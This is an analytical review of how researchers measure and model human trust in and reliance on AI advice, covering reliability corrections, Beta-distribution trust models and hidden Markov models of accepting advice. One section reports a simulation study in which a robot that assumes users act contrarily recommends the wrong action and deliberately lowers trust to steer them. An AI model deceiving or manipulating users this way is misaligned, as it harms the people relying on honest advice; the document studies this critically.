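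Spillner and colleagues do not report reliabilities, so the values of .9 for the questionnaire and .5 for the switch rate are assumptions. A reliability of .9 would be good for a questionnaire with many items. Their results allow a rough check of the .5. Participants initially disagreed with the AI in about six of the 15 cases, and their switch rates had a standard deviation of 26.3 percentage points. With six decisions each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 18 points. Chance therefore accounts for a little under half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), which leaves a reliability of just over .5.

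The agreement rate is harder to correct. Its standard deviation was 12.5 points, and with 15 decisions per participant, chance alone could produce about 11. If participants were equally likely to agree with the AI in every case, the reliability would be only about .18, and the true correlation with trust would be about .62. The cases did differ, which makes the actual reliability higher and .62 too high. The correction depends heavily on this reliability, which researchers rarely publish.

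Measurement error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the questionnaire has a reliability of .9, a true correlation of 1 would appear as .25 only if the behavioural measure had a reliability of about .07. Both estimates of its reliability are well above that. In the switch rate example, correcting for error raises the variance the two measures share from about 6% to about 14%. The original correlation is uncertain, and the same correction moves the ends of its confidence interval from .09 and .39 to about .13 and .58.

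The remaining disagreement between reports and behaviour may reflect a real difference between attitude and conduct. Or the questionnaire may consistently measure something other than trust, such as how pleasant the system was to use. A reliability of .9 would not rule out the second explanation, because reliability measures only consistency.

A researcher can reduce the uncertainty by collecting more disagreements from each person and reporting the reliability of both measures. The reliability of a switch rate can be estimated by randomly splitting each person's disagreements in half, calculating the rate for each half, and checking how well the two rates agree across people. Because each half contains only half the decisions, the result has to be adjusted upwards to give the reliability of the full measure.

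### Two readings of the gap

A low correlation between reports and behaviour does not show which measure is flawed. Reports may be a poor measure of reliance, or behaviour may be a poor measure of trust.

The main argument against reports is that people tend to understate their reliance on AI. People expected to use AI less than others actually did, remembered asking it to decide for them less often than their messages show, and underestimated how far an AI summary had moved their ratings. Random errors would go in both directions, so this pattern suggests that people don't notice the AI's influence or don't like to admit it. Either would distort reports made after a decision too. Ratings can also change when behaviour does not. Participants who felt ignorant about university matters lowered their trust scores but not their reliance, so estimating their reliance from those scores would have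 given the wrong answer. Raees and Papangelis similarly warn in their review that self-assessed measures do not necessarily help to measure actual reliance.

The argument against inferring trust from behaviour is that people follow advice for many reasons. A student who has no idea of the answer loses little by taking a suggestion from a chatbot she distrusts. The drop from 61% to 21% when students were sure of their own answers suggests that many were following advice they didn't trust. John Lee and Neville Moray's account, in which people weigh trust in the system against confidence in themselves, predicts this drop. A trust rating measures only one side of that comparison, so it should correlate weakly with behaviour even if every user reports her trust perfectly. Among students who never learned the right answers, ratings reflected the chatbot's quality but final decisions did not. A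 researcher who inferred trust from those decisions would have concluded that four failures in a row did not affect students' trust.

That last piece of evidence has a weakness, because the ratings may have agreed with students' behaviour over the whole session instead of in the final conversation. In the first four conversations, when students were surer of their own answers, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them in 53% of disagreements, compared with 83% for the always-right one. This difference appeared even though students hadn't learned the answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have based their ratings on how often they had gone along with the chatbot.

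Some results fit two interpretations equally well. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites an experiment in which radiologists judged the same advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance. A researcher measuring reliance would call the ratings misleading, while one measuring trust would say they reflected a real dislike of AI that didn't show in the radiologists' decisions.

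For trust ratings, the second reading seems better supported. There are good reasons to expect trust and reliance to differ, and the students' reliance changed with their own confidence much as we would expect from those reasons. But we can conclude little from this about reports of reliance, because nearly all of the evidence comes from questions about trust, future use or past use. People could judge accurately whether a piece of advice changed their minds and still give trust ratings that correlate with behaviour at only .25.

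### A test that would separate them

To decide between the readings, a researcher needs a measure of influence that does not depend on what users say. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a comparison of ways to combine human and AI judgements, uses one for experiments in which people see the advice from the start. A control group decides each case without advice, and its match rate with the AI is used to infer the advised group's switch rate. If 60% of the control group and 80% of the advised group reach the AI's answer, the advice changed the answers of an estimated half of the people who would otherwise have disagreed with the AI (20 / 40 = 50%). If only 64% of the advised group reach it, the estimate is 10%.

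*Beyond AI advice* sets negative results, where people appear to move away from the advice, to zero. With small groups, some of these results are only noise, and zeroing them while keeping the positive noise makes the average too high. A test of self-reports should keep the negative values.

Right after each decision, the researcher would then ask advised users how much the recommendation influenced it and how much they trust the system. Suppose the advice has an influence of 50% on one case and 10% on another. If users rate its influence at 6 out of 10 on the first and 2 on the second, and the pattern holds over many cases, their reports track reliance. If trust ratings in the same experiment still predict switching poorly, the cause must be the difference between trust and reliance, and behaviour is a poor measure of trust. If users instead rate its influence at 3 in both cases, they cannot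 or will not report how the advice affected them, and their reports are a poor measure of reliance.

This comparison can be made between cases but not between people. It could also overstate the agreement if users simply reported more influence on hard cases, where advice usually has more effect. To rule this out, the researcher could vary something that changes the influence of the advice but not the difficulty of the case, such as the AI's displayed confidence. Accurate reports should still rise and fall with the measured influence.

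If behaviour is a poor measure of trust because other things also affect it, trust should predict switching much better when those things are held constant. As a second test, the researcher could ask users how sure they are before they see the advice, and compare only decisions made with the same confidence and the same amount at stake. If the correlation rose from .25 to .60, that would mean the ratings had been informative all along, and differences in self-confidence or stakes had hidden the link between trust and switching. A correlation that stayed at .25 after correction for measurement error would suggest that the problem lies in the ratings.

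## Trust models fitted to what people report

A person's trust ratings may rise and fall in a regular way as they see an AI succeed and fail, even though a rating poorly predicts that person's next decision. A trust model that captures this pattern can estimate someone's trust between ratings, so researchers don't have to ask for a rating after every case. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) presents such a model for people who work with robots. The model uses only the robot's record of successes and failures and the person's ratings so far, so it can also be applied to AI advice if users find out the right answers.

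### How the Beta model works

Guo and Yang put trust on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). They treat each rating as a random draw from a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each value between 0 and 1 is. Two positive numbers determine the curve: α, which stands for the person's accumulated good experience with the AI, and β, which stands for the bad. The expected rating is the good experience as a share of the total:

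expected trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount, the success gain, to α. Each failure adds another fixed amount, the failure gain, to β. The model therefore has four parameters for each person: the starting values of α and β and the two gains.

Suppose a user starts with α = 6 and β = 4, and has a success gain of 1 and a failure gain of 3.

| Event | α | β | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
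| Start | 6 | 4 | .60 |
| One success | 7 | 4 | .64 |
| One failure | 7 | 7 | .50 |
| 20 further successes | 27 | 7 | .79 |
| One failure | 27 | 10 | .73 |

The first failure lowers trust by 14 points out of 100 and the second by only 6. The failure gain is 3 both times, but the second drop is smaller because the user has much more experience to weigh against the failure by then. Guo and Yang chose the Beta distribution partly because it reproduces the way trust settles with experience and can make failures count for more than successes.

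Over a long series, the starting values stop mattering. Expected trust approaches a level that depends on the two gains and on r, the share of cases in which the AI is right:

long-run trust = r × success gain / (r × success gain + (1 − r) × failure gain)

If an AI is right 80% of the time, the example user's trust in it would settle at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.57.

The model ignores the order of successes and failures. It gives the same expected trust after 20 successes followed by 5 failures as after 5 failures followed by 20 successes, although many people would probably have more trust in the AI that had improved. In *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024), Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues add a factor that discounts older experience, but they tested their version on a single participant.

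### Fitting the model to one person

A new user has given only a few ratings, which is too little to pin down four numbers. Guo and Yang fill the gap with data from other people. They first fit the model to each person who has already worked with the AI, by finding the four values that make that person's ratings most probable. The spread of these values across people becomes the prior, a statement of which values are common before anyone has seen the new user's ratings. The best values for the new user, written together as θ, are those that maximise:

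Σ log Beta(tᵢ; αᵢ, βᵢ) + log P(θ)

Here tᵢ is the rating after case i. The sum measures how well the values θ explain the user's own ratings, and the prior P(θ) measures how common such values are among other people. The prior has a strong influence when the user has given only two or three ratings, and its influence fades as more ratings accumulate.

The researcher refits the model whenever the user gives a new rating. Between ratings, the four values stay the same, and expected trust changes only with the AI's successes and failures.

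### The test on 39 people

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment. Each of 39 participants steered four simulated drones with a joystick and looked for threats in the drones' photographs, but could see only one task at a time. An automatic detector, which was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, signalled whether it had found a threat. Participants completed 100 trials and rated their trust after each.

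The researchers treated each participant in turn as the new user and took the prior from the other 38. They gave the model the participant's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, and used the model to predict each rating from trial 11 onwards. The table shows the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Model | Average error | Standard deviation across people |
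|---|---|---|
| Beta model | .072 | .053 |
| ARMAV (Lee and Moray) | .101 | .052 |
| Optimo (Xu and Dudek) | .139 | .080 |

An error of .072 is about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The differences between the Beta model and the other two models were both statistically significant. But Guo and Yang had simplified the other two so that all three used only the detector's record. Optimo normally also uses the person's behaviour, such as when they step in to correct the robot, so the table doesn't show how well its full version would have done.

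Guo and Yang's test also doesn't compare the Beta model with a simpler prediction, that the next rating will equal the last one. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) show in *The Belief Update Gate* how hard that prediction could be to beat. They reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After learning whether the AI had been right, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of trials, and it changed by less than five points in 76.4%. Repeating the last rating would be less accurate in Guo and Yang's test, where the last available rating could be ten trials old. But without the comparison, we can't tell how much better the Beta model predicts ratings.

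The average error also hides large differences between people. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) fitted the same model to 130 people who used a less accurate detector, right 62% to 70% of the time, and sorted them by average trust and by the model's error. For 91 people whose ratings followed the model, the average error was .057. It was also low, at .064, for 25 "disbelievers", whose ratings were easy to predict because they stayed near the bottom of the scale. For the remaining 14 people, about one in nine, the error was .243 even with a rating after every trial. They were called "oscillators" because their ratings swung widely.

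### What happens when people report less often

Guo and Yang also varied how many ratings the model received. In some runs they changed the length of the training period, in which participants rate their trust after every trial, and in others they changed the gap between later ratings. The third column of the table shows the number of ratings available for predicting the final trial.

| Training trials | Later ratings | Ratings available | Average error |
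|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Every 2nd trial | 54 | .059 |
| 10 | Every 5th trial | 27 | .064 |
| 10 | Every 10th trial | 18 | .072 |
| 10 | Every 25th trial | 13 | .085 |
| 5 | Every 10th trial | 14 | .076 |
| 20 | Every 10th trial | 27 | .071 |
| 40 | Every 10th trial | 45 | .068 |

Using 13 ratings instead of 54 increases the prediction error by less than 50%, because the prior and the detector's record supply much of the information the missing ratings would have provided.

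Ratings are more useful when they are spread out. Two of the designs use 27 ratings, but the error is .064 when most of them come later in the session and .071 when 20 of them come at the start. Even 45 ratings give a larger error than 27 if most of the 45 come in the first 40 trials. The longer training periods should have had an advantage, because Guo and Yang measured the error only after training, and most participants' ratings varied most at the start. A researcher limited to 27 ratings would therefore do better with a short training period followed by ratings throughout the rest of the session.

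Accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate parameters, since different combinations of values can produce similar ratings over a short series. Biswas and colleagues simulated users who each gave ten ratings generated from a known model, then tested whether their usual method would pick that model from a set of candidates. It succeeded for 60% of simulated users who never changed their rating, and for 40% of those who responded differently to successes and failures, as the Beta model describes with its two gains. For several other models it succeeded less than 10% of the time. The study tested the choice between models rather than estimates of their parameters, but ten ratings are clearly too few to diagnose how a particular person learns.

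### What a good fit proves

Suppose the user in the worked example always reports .1 more trust than she has. Her first rating is around .70 instead of .60, so the fitted starting values will be closer to 7 and 3 than to 6 and 4. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, her ratings will settle near .67 instead of .57. A model with a success gain of 1 reproduces that level only if its failure gain is about 2, although failures actually count three times as much for her as successes. The fitted model will still predict her next rating well, because that rating will be inflated too. The prior won't correct the mistake if other people exaggerate for the same reason.

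Other errors in reports affect different parameters.

Random noise, such as an unsteady hand on a slider, scatters a person's ratings and so makes all four numbers smaller. Multiplying them all by ten leaves every expected rating unchanged but narrows the curve around it. With α = 6 and β = 4, ratings have a standard deviation of .15, and with 60 and 40 it is .05. In Chung and Yang's data, the average success gain was 2.21 among people whose ratings followed the model and 0.04 among the oscillators. The oscillators' starting values were also smaller, adding up to 7.3 on average compared with 360, so one success added roughly 0.6% to the starting total in both groups. Gains should therefore be compared between people only as a share of their starting values.

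Noise can also make people seem slower to learn, because the Beta model uses one curve to represent both how trust develops and how imprecisely people report it. The curve narrows as experience accumulates. In the worked example, its standard deviation falls from .15 at the start to .07 after 22 cases. Dagdanov and colleagues mention this automatic narrowing as a limitation of their version. If a user's ratings are as noisy at the end as at the beginning, the model can fit the late ratings only by keeping the curve wide, which requires gains that are small compared with the starting values.

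A similar problem occurs in a different kind of model, which predicts today's mood from yesterday's. Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker (2015), in *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling*, estimated that 30% to 50% of the variance in eight women's daily mood reports was measurement error. Ignoring this error shrinks the estimated carry-over from one day to the next by the same proportion, so if 40% of the variance is error, a true value of .60 will be estimated as .36. Schuurman and colleagues recommend adding a separate term for the error, which the Beta model lacks. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) uses a cruder remedy and averages trust ratings over sets of three trials, which removes some of the noise but also blurs the response to any single failure.

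Carried-over ratings mainly reduce the gains, because a user who leaves the slider where it was appears to have learned nothing from the latest outcome. Biswas and colleagues compared changes in ratings with the changes a rational learner would make, using a Beta calculation much like Guo and Yang's. Ratings moved about half as far as they should have over all trials (a slope of .49), but the slope was .95 in trials where the rating moved at all. The difference shows how much unchanged ratings affect the result, though the second slope is not a better estimate of how people learn, because it excludes trials where users considered the evidence and reasonably kept their rating.

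Identical ratings also have no scatter, so they push all four parameters up, whereas noise pushes them down. Someone who has stopped bothering with the slider then looks like someone with a firm opinion. The model cannot separate the two, because its predicted ratings also move less as a session goes on. In the reanalysis, about 37% of ratings moved in each of the first three trials of a task and roughly 29% to 33% after that. People who never moved the slider had no less reason to move it than others did, since the outcomes they saw differed just as much from their stated beliefs. By the end of a task, their ratings were an average of 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 for other people. Biswas and colleagues warn that some of them may have changed their minds by too little to report.

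Changes in how people use the rating scale distort the balance between the two gains. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, review studies in which people answered the same questions many times. In some of these studies, ratings started high and fell for no apparent reason, and a strong experience could change what people meant by the top of the scale. Suppose our user's ratings drift down by .1 over a long session while her trust stays the same. Her ratings will end near .47 instead of .57, and the model will need a failure gain of about 4.5 instead of 3 to reproduce that level. A researcher would mistake the drift for a sign that she was unusually unforgiving of failures.

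Repeated rating can also push answers upwards. In *Anchoring biases affect repeated scores of thermal, moisture, tactile and comfort sensations*, people who rated every five minutes how hot, wet and uncomfortable they felt during exercise gave higher ratings than people who answered only once. The paper attributes this to the influence of earlier answers. A researcher could check for the same effect by comparing people who first rate their trust at trial 50 with people who have already rated it 49 times.

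Researchers add another distortion when they turn answers into numbers. Dagdanov and colleagues converted a seven-point scale to percentages, with the midpoint at 50% and the three points above it at 70%, 90% and 100%. The step from the sixth point to the seventh counts half as much as the step from the fifth to the sixth. The researchers acknowledge that the distances between points may differ from person to person, and the fitted gains depend on the distances they chose.

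### The assumption of truthful reporting

Guo and Yang treat people's ratings as the "ground truth" and measure every prediction error against them. In *TIP*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) extend the Beta model to teams of several people and robots. They explicitly assume that people can express trust as a single number and that they report it truthfully to their teammates.

The assumption is easier to see in a team, where one person uses another's rating as evidence. In one experiment, 15 pairs of people searched for threats with two drones, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. After each of 15 sessions, participants rated the drone they had just used and showed the rating to their partner, who updated their own rating of that drone. Suppose Ann trusts Ben's drone at .5 and Ben rates it at .8. The model increases Ann's good experience with the drone in proportion to the .3 difference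 times her trust in Ben.

If Ben trusts the drone at .6 but reports .8, Ann still responds to the .8, so the model can predict her ratings correctly. It can also predict Ben's ratings if he keeps exaggerating. The model would be wrong only about how much Ben trusts the drone, and no prediction error would reveal that. Guo, Yang and Shi allow for some randomness in each rating, which covers honest imprecision but not a consistent bias in one direction.

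Their participants had a reason to be honest, because bonuses depended on the team's performance. A doctor rating a system her hospital has just bought may, out of politeness, report more trust in it than she has.

Using the partner's ratings reduced the model's error from .085 to .057 for the better drone and from .107 to .082 for the worse one. Guo, Yang and Shi fitted six parameters to a participant's 16 ratings of a drone and measured the error on the same 16 ratings, so these figures can't be compared with Guo and Yang's .072, which is a forecast error. The version without the partner's ratings had only four parameters, so it would probably have fitted less closely even if partners didn't influence each other.

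### From reported trust to reliance

The Beta model should predict a person's next trust rating when the person's ratings respond fairly steadily to outcomes, the AI's accuracy stays constant, and each outcome is a clear success or failure that the person learns about immediately. Guo and Yang list the last two conditions among their model's limitations, and add that their participants completed all 100 trials within a short time. Many uses of AI advice don't meet these conditions, because users often don't learn the right answer straight away.

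Even a perfect forecast of someone's trust rating would not show what they do with the advice. Chung and Yang recorded how often participants followed the detector without looking at the photographs themselves. People whose ratings the model predicted well did this in 42% of trials, and oscillators in 40%, although the model's error was about four times as large for the oscillators. How well the model predicts someone's ratings is therefore a poor guide to how they use the detector. Their level of trust is a better guide, since disbelievers followed the detector unchecked in only 18% of trials. But disbelievers were also more confident in their own performance than the people whose ratings the model predicted well, so distrust may not be the whole reason. Behaviour also varied widely within the well-predicted group, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

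People also respond to things that are not in the AI's record. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) reports a small online experiment in which people searched a simulated building alongside a robot. In each round, they decided whether to accept the robot's findings before seeing them. One robot always earned points for the team, but after the third round it began to warn that it would have trouble identifying targets. The number of people who accepted its findings fell from 23 to 13. Another robot always lost points, and acceptance rose from 10 people to 18 when it apologised and promised to improve. The effect wore off after about two rounds. The Beta model counts only successes and failures, so it would have raised expected trust in the first robot and lowered it in the second.

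To predict reliance, a researcher must also convert trust into a probability of accepting advice. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) does this by combining the Beta model of trust with a separate model of behaviour. Testing the conversion requires data on both trust and behaviour. The experiment reanalysed in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas and colleagues, 2026) collected such data by recording, on every trial, what participants believed about the AI's accuracy and, separately, whether they let it decide.

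## Trust models fitted to what people accept and reject

The Beta model needs trust ratings, which a system in everyday use rarely has. Few users would answer a question after every recommendation, but the system can easily record whether they accepted it. Several research groups have therefore tried to infer trust from these choices alone. Their models can predict fairly well what a person will do next, but it is harder to show that the quantity they infer is trust.

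### Trust as a hidden state

The usual tool is a hidden Markov model. It assumes that the user is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe, such as high trust or low trust. The next state depends only on the current one and on what has just happened, which is what "Markov" means. The model consists of three sets of probabilities:

- **Initial probabilities** give the chance that a user starts in each state.
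- **Transition probabilities** give the chance of moving from one state to another after a particular experience, such as a wrong recommendation.
- **Response probabilities** give the chance of accepting advice in each state.

An algorithm searches for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Trust ratings play no part in the calculation.

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, fitted such a model to data from a game in which people searched buildings for gunmen. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour, and the participant then chose which to wear. The robot was right 70% of the time. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 seconds in heavy armour, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds. Each participant completed three missions of 15 buildings. In one mission the robot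 gave only its recommendation, in another it added a danger reading, and in the third it also showed seven thermal images from inside the building. The researchers excluded 25 people who responded very slowly, which left 196.

In the fitted model, people in the high-trust state accept the recommendation 97.87% of the time, and people in the low-trust state reject it 99.71% of the time. About 87% of people start in the high-trust state. The chance of changing state depends on what the robot recommends, whether its last recommendation was right, and how much information it shows.

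The two response probabilities describe how closely each state corresponds to a response, not how well the model predicts a participant's next response. In this model, being in the low-trust state means little more than being about to reject the advice. To predict the next response, the model must first predict the next state, which is much less certain. Most of what the model shows about people is therefore in its transition probabilities, which describe when they go from accepting advice to rejecting it.

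### How much one choice reveals

After each choice, the model updates the probability that the user is in the high-trust state, using Bayes' rule:

Pr(high | reject) = Pr(reject | high) × Pr(high) / Pr(reject)

Suppose a user is equally likely to start in the high-trust or the low-trust state. If users accept advice with probability .97 in the high-trust state and .03 in the low-trust state, one rejection reduces the chance of high trust from 50% to 3%. If the acceptance probabilities are .9 and .5, the same rejection reduces it only to .1 / (.1 + .5) = 17%.

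| Chance of accepting (high trust, low trust) | Chance of high trust after one rejection | After one acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| .97, .03 | 3% | 97% |
| .90, .50 | 17% | 64% |

With the second pair of probabilities, raising the chance of high trust from 50% to 97% would take six acceptances in a row. After a single rejection, bringing it back above 50% would take three acceptances. These figures assume the user's state stays the same. A real model also applies the transition probabilities between choices, so older evidence gradually counts for less.

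Users' choices to accept or reject automation reveal much more about their trust in some cases than in others. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), students supervised a simulated robot arm that collected objects from shelves. They could let the arm proceed or take over with a joystick. The researchers fitted a model with two trust states, high and low, to data from 33 students, who each completed 71 trials. When an obstacle made the trial hard, students let the arm proceed with probability .94 in the high-trust state and .43 in the low-trust state. In easy trials, the probabilities were 1 and .97.

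If high and low trust are equally likely at first, the probability of high trust rises to 69% when the user lets the arm proceed in a hard trial, but only to 51% when they do so in an easy one. A long record of easy cases may therefore give almost no evidence of whether a user's trust is high, just as cases in which the user already agrees with the AI give no evidence of whether they would switch to its answer.

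The low-trust state was also harder to estimate precisely, perhaps because students were in it less often. The estimate of .43 had a standard error of .15, so the true probability could plausibly range from about .14 to .72. Precise estimates for trusting users don't guarantee precise estimates for distrustful users, whom a system may most need to recognise.

### Predicting decisions about income

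Li and colleagues tested a hidden Markov model on decisions made with AI advice. They showed 245 participants profiles of people, with details such as age, education and occupation, and asked whether the person in each profile earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first practised on five profiles without help. They then judged 20 more with an AI's prediction in view, and learned the right answer after each. The AI's prediction was correct for 15 of the 20. Participants gained 10 points for each correct decision, and for each wrong one some lost 5 points and others lost 20.

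The model has three states instead of two, because three gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. A participant's background affects the initial state. The profile, the penalty and the outcome of the previous decision affect both the transitions between states and the chance that the participant accepts advice in each state.

Li and colleagues fitted the model to four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest, repeating this until everyone had been in the test group. They compared it with three standard machine-learning methods and two other models, one in which people weigh the expected gains and losses of following the AI and one that updates trust with a fixed equation. They scored predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if two proportions are both high. For rejections, these are the share of predicted rejections that happened and the share of actual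 rejections that the model predicted. They averaged the scores for acceptances and rejections so that a model could not do well by predicting that everyone would accept.

The hidden Markov model predicted individual decisions better than all the alternatives. The fixed-equation model was sometimes as good at predicting what share of participants would accept the advice, but it was significantly worse at predicting which of them would.

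The result is good evidence that a hidden state helps to predict behaviour, because the model was tested on new people. But part of the advantage may come from memory, since a hidden state carries information forward from earlier outcomes, while two of the machine-learning methods used only the latest one. The experiment also used a one-step procedure, so the model predicted agreement with the AI, including cases where people would have chosen the same answer without advice.

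### Accepting what one would have chosen anyway

Research on human-robot teams often uses a formula that allows for this kind of agreement. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, give the probability of accepting a recommendation as:

Pr(accept) = t + (1 − t)q

Here t is trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, and q is the probability that the user would choose the recommended action on her own. With probability t, she follows the recommendation. Otherwise she makes her own choice, which may match the recommendation.

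In a choice between two actions, Bhat and colleagues calculate q from the rewards the user can expect:

q = exp(κR₁) / (exp(κR₁) + exp(κR₂))

R₁ is the expected reward of the recommended action, judged by the user's own values, and R₂ is the expected reward of the other action. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) call κ a rationality coefficient in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. A user who decides for herself chooses at random if κ is 0, and chooses the action with the higher reward more reliably as κ increases.

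An acceptance rate alone cannot determine t. Suppose a user accepts 80% of recommendations. Solving the formula for t gives:

t = (0.80 − q) / (1 − q)

The value of t is .6 if q is .5, but only .2 if q is .75. Both values of q could come from the same task. If the recommended action is better by one unit of reward, q is .5 when κ is 0 and .75 when κ is about 1.1. As with any one-step record, more acceptances would not settle which value of t is right.

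The formula can be rearranged as q + (1 − q)t, which has the same form as the equation for the agreement rate, with q in place of the match rate and t in place of the switch rate. If a researcher sets q to the match rate, and users keep every initial decision that matches the advice, t equals the switch rate. In the earlier example, t would be .625 for user A and 0 for user B.

If users sometimes abandon a matching answer, t falls below the switch rate. With a match rate of 75%, abandoning just 4% of matching answers lowers t by .75 × .04 / .25 = .12.

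Even when t and the switch rate are equal, they can describe different ways of deciding. The formula assumes that a user either defers to the advice or ignores it, so it fits the doctor who never opens the X-ray. The doctor who gives up her own diagnosis of bronchitis is better described by a switch rate.

Researchers can separate t from q by using cases that differ in how often people would choose the recommended action unaided. Suppose a control group without advice chooses it in 50% of one set of cases and 75% of another. Advised users with a t of .6 should accept 80% and 90% of the recommendations, while those with a t of .2 should accept 60% and 80%. This works only if t is the same in both sets. It may not be, since Tejeda and colleagues found that people switched more often when they were unsure of their own answer.

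Another way is to estimate t from other data. Bhat and colleagues used the Beta model for t and had participants rate their trust after every decision, so their system could use acceptances and rejections to learn what each participant valued. The participants were 12 engineering students. They searched 40 sites in each of three missions and decided whether to use an armoured robot, which protected them but took time to deploy. A student who kept rejecting advice to go without the robot probably valued safety more than speed.

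The formula also shows how much a choice reveals about a user's values. Suppose a student would choose the recommended action either 20% or 80% of the time unaided, and the system has to infer which. If t is .9, she will accept the recommendation with probability .92 or .98, so an acceptance barely distinguishes the two cases. If t is .2, the probabilities are .36 and .84, so an acceptance is much more informative. A rejection is four times as likely in the 20% case as in the 80% case, whatever t is. If she exaggerates her trust, the system will therefore learn too little from what she accepts.

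Students agreed most often with the version of the system that learned their values and based its recommendations on them, and they also gave it the highest trust ratings. The ratings are better evidence of trust than the agreement is. When a system recommends what people already prefer, q rises, so they will accept more recommendations even if their trust hasn't changed.

### What distrustful users do

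The formula assumes that a user who does not follow the advice makes her own decision, which researchers call the disuse model. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang compare it with a model in which she instead does the opposite of what the robot recommends. In that second model, a user whose trust is .33 follows the robot a third of the time and does the opposite the rest of the time.

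A robot that plans ahead would treat these users differently. If it predicts that a distrustful user will ignore it, its best policy is to give honest advice and try to earn her trust. If it predicts that she will do the opposite of what it recommends, it can get the intended result by recommending the wrong action. Guo, Shi and Yang found that such a robot would even try to lower trust that was near the middle of the scale, because a user who reliably does the opposite is as easy to steer as one who reliably obeys. In their model, trust also fell faster than it rose, so lowering it was the quicker way to make the user easy to steer.

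The researchers simulated missions in which a robot advised a person on whether to wear protective gear at 15 sites. They varied how the robot assumed the person would behave and how the simulated person actually behaved, and ran each combination 10,000 times. The table shows results for simulated people who began with low trust (.33) and a robot that detected threats accurately. Scores are penalties for injury and lost time, so those closer to zero are better.

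| Robot assumes | Person's behaviour | Average score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disuse | Disuse | −711 | .48 |
| Reverse psychology | Disuse | −809 | .22 |
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −768 | .22 |
| Disuse | Reverse psychology | −878 | .48 |

A wrong assumption led to a loss of about 100 points in either direction. When people began with more trust (.67), the loss was at most 16 points, because the two models differ mainly in their predictions about distrustful users.

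Mistaking disuse for reverse psychology also left trust lower at the end, at .22 instead of .48. For example, a diagnostic system that predicts the doctor will do the opposite of what it recommends might suggest bronchitis when it has evidence of pneumonia. If she was going to make up her own mind, she has lost useful advice, and when the diagnosis turns out to be wrong, she has good reason to trust the system less.

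Guo, Shi and Yang proposed giving the robot an extra reward for gaining trust, largest early in the mission. For a robot that wrongly assumed reverse psychology, this raised the score from −809 to −763 and final trust from .22 to .35, but for a robot that was right to assume it, the score fell from −768 to −833.

An acceptance rate often cannot show which model is correct. Suppose a user would choose the recommended action half the time anyway (q = .5), and accepts 60% of recommendations. Her trust is .2 under the disuse model and .6 under the reverse psychology model. But under the disuse model, acceptance cannot fall below q, because a user who ignores the advice completely still agrees with it that often by coincidence. If she accepted only 30%, she must be doing the opposite at least some of the time, or reacting against the advice in some other way.

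No people took part in the simulations, and the evidence that Guo, Shi and Yang cite for reverse psychology comes from interactions between humans. Their results show what could go wrong with a mistaken assumption, but not how many users are contrarian. Bhat and colleagues chose the disuse model partly because it gives the robot no reason to manipulate the person, as long as the two value the same things.

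### Whether the hidden state is trust

A hidden Markov model produces numbered states, and the researcher has to name them. Li and colleagues calculated how often people accepted advice in each of the model's three states, sorted the states by this rate, and labelled them low, medium and high trust. They did not ask participants about trust, so the labels rest on acceptance alone, and acceptance could equally reflect stakes, self-confidence or workload.

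The building-search game shows how stakes can look like trust. Suppose a participant sees only the robot's verdict and correctly believes that it is right 70% of the time. When it recommends light armour, there is a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice will take her an average of:

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds

A participant with a fixed and accurate opinion that the robot is probably right would still reject every recommendation of light armour, because heavy armour always takes 7 seconds and is therefore the better choice. She would accept every recommendation of heavy armour. The model would show her trust falling and recovering throughout the mission.

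The participants did not know how reliable the robot was, but their choices fit this pattern. In the model, people had a more than 91% chance of being in the high-trust state after the robot recommended heavy armour, whatever had happened before. Akash and colleagues describe this as over-trust in low-risk situations, and also as caution, because participants would rather risk wasting 4 seconds than losing 20. If caution is the explanation, the high-trust state partly measures people's preference for heavy armour.

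Self-confidence is also hard to separate from trust. In most conditions of the game, people were most likely to move from high to low trust when the robot showed them thermal images. Akash and colleagues suggest that the images helped participants adjust their trust correctly. But a participant who can see gunmen in an image has reason to reject the robot's advice about that building even if her opinion of the robot hasn't changed. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes a model of the choice between manual and automatic control that reproduces several known relationships between trust, self-confidence and reliance. A model with only one hidden state must combine the effects of trust and self-confidence in that state.

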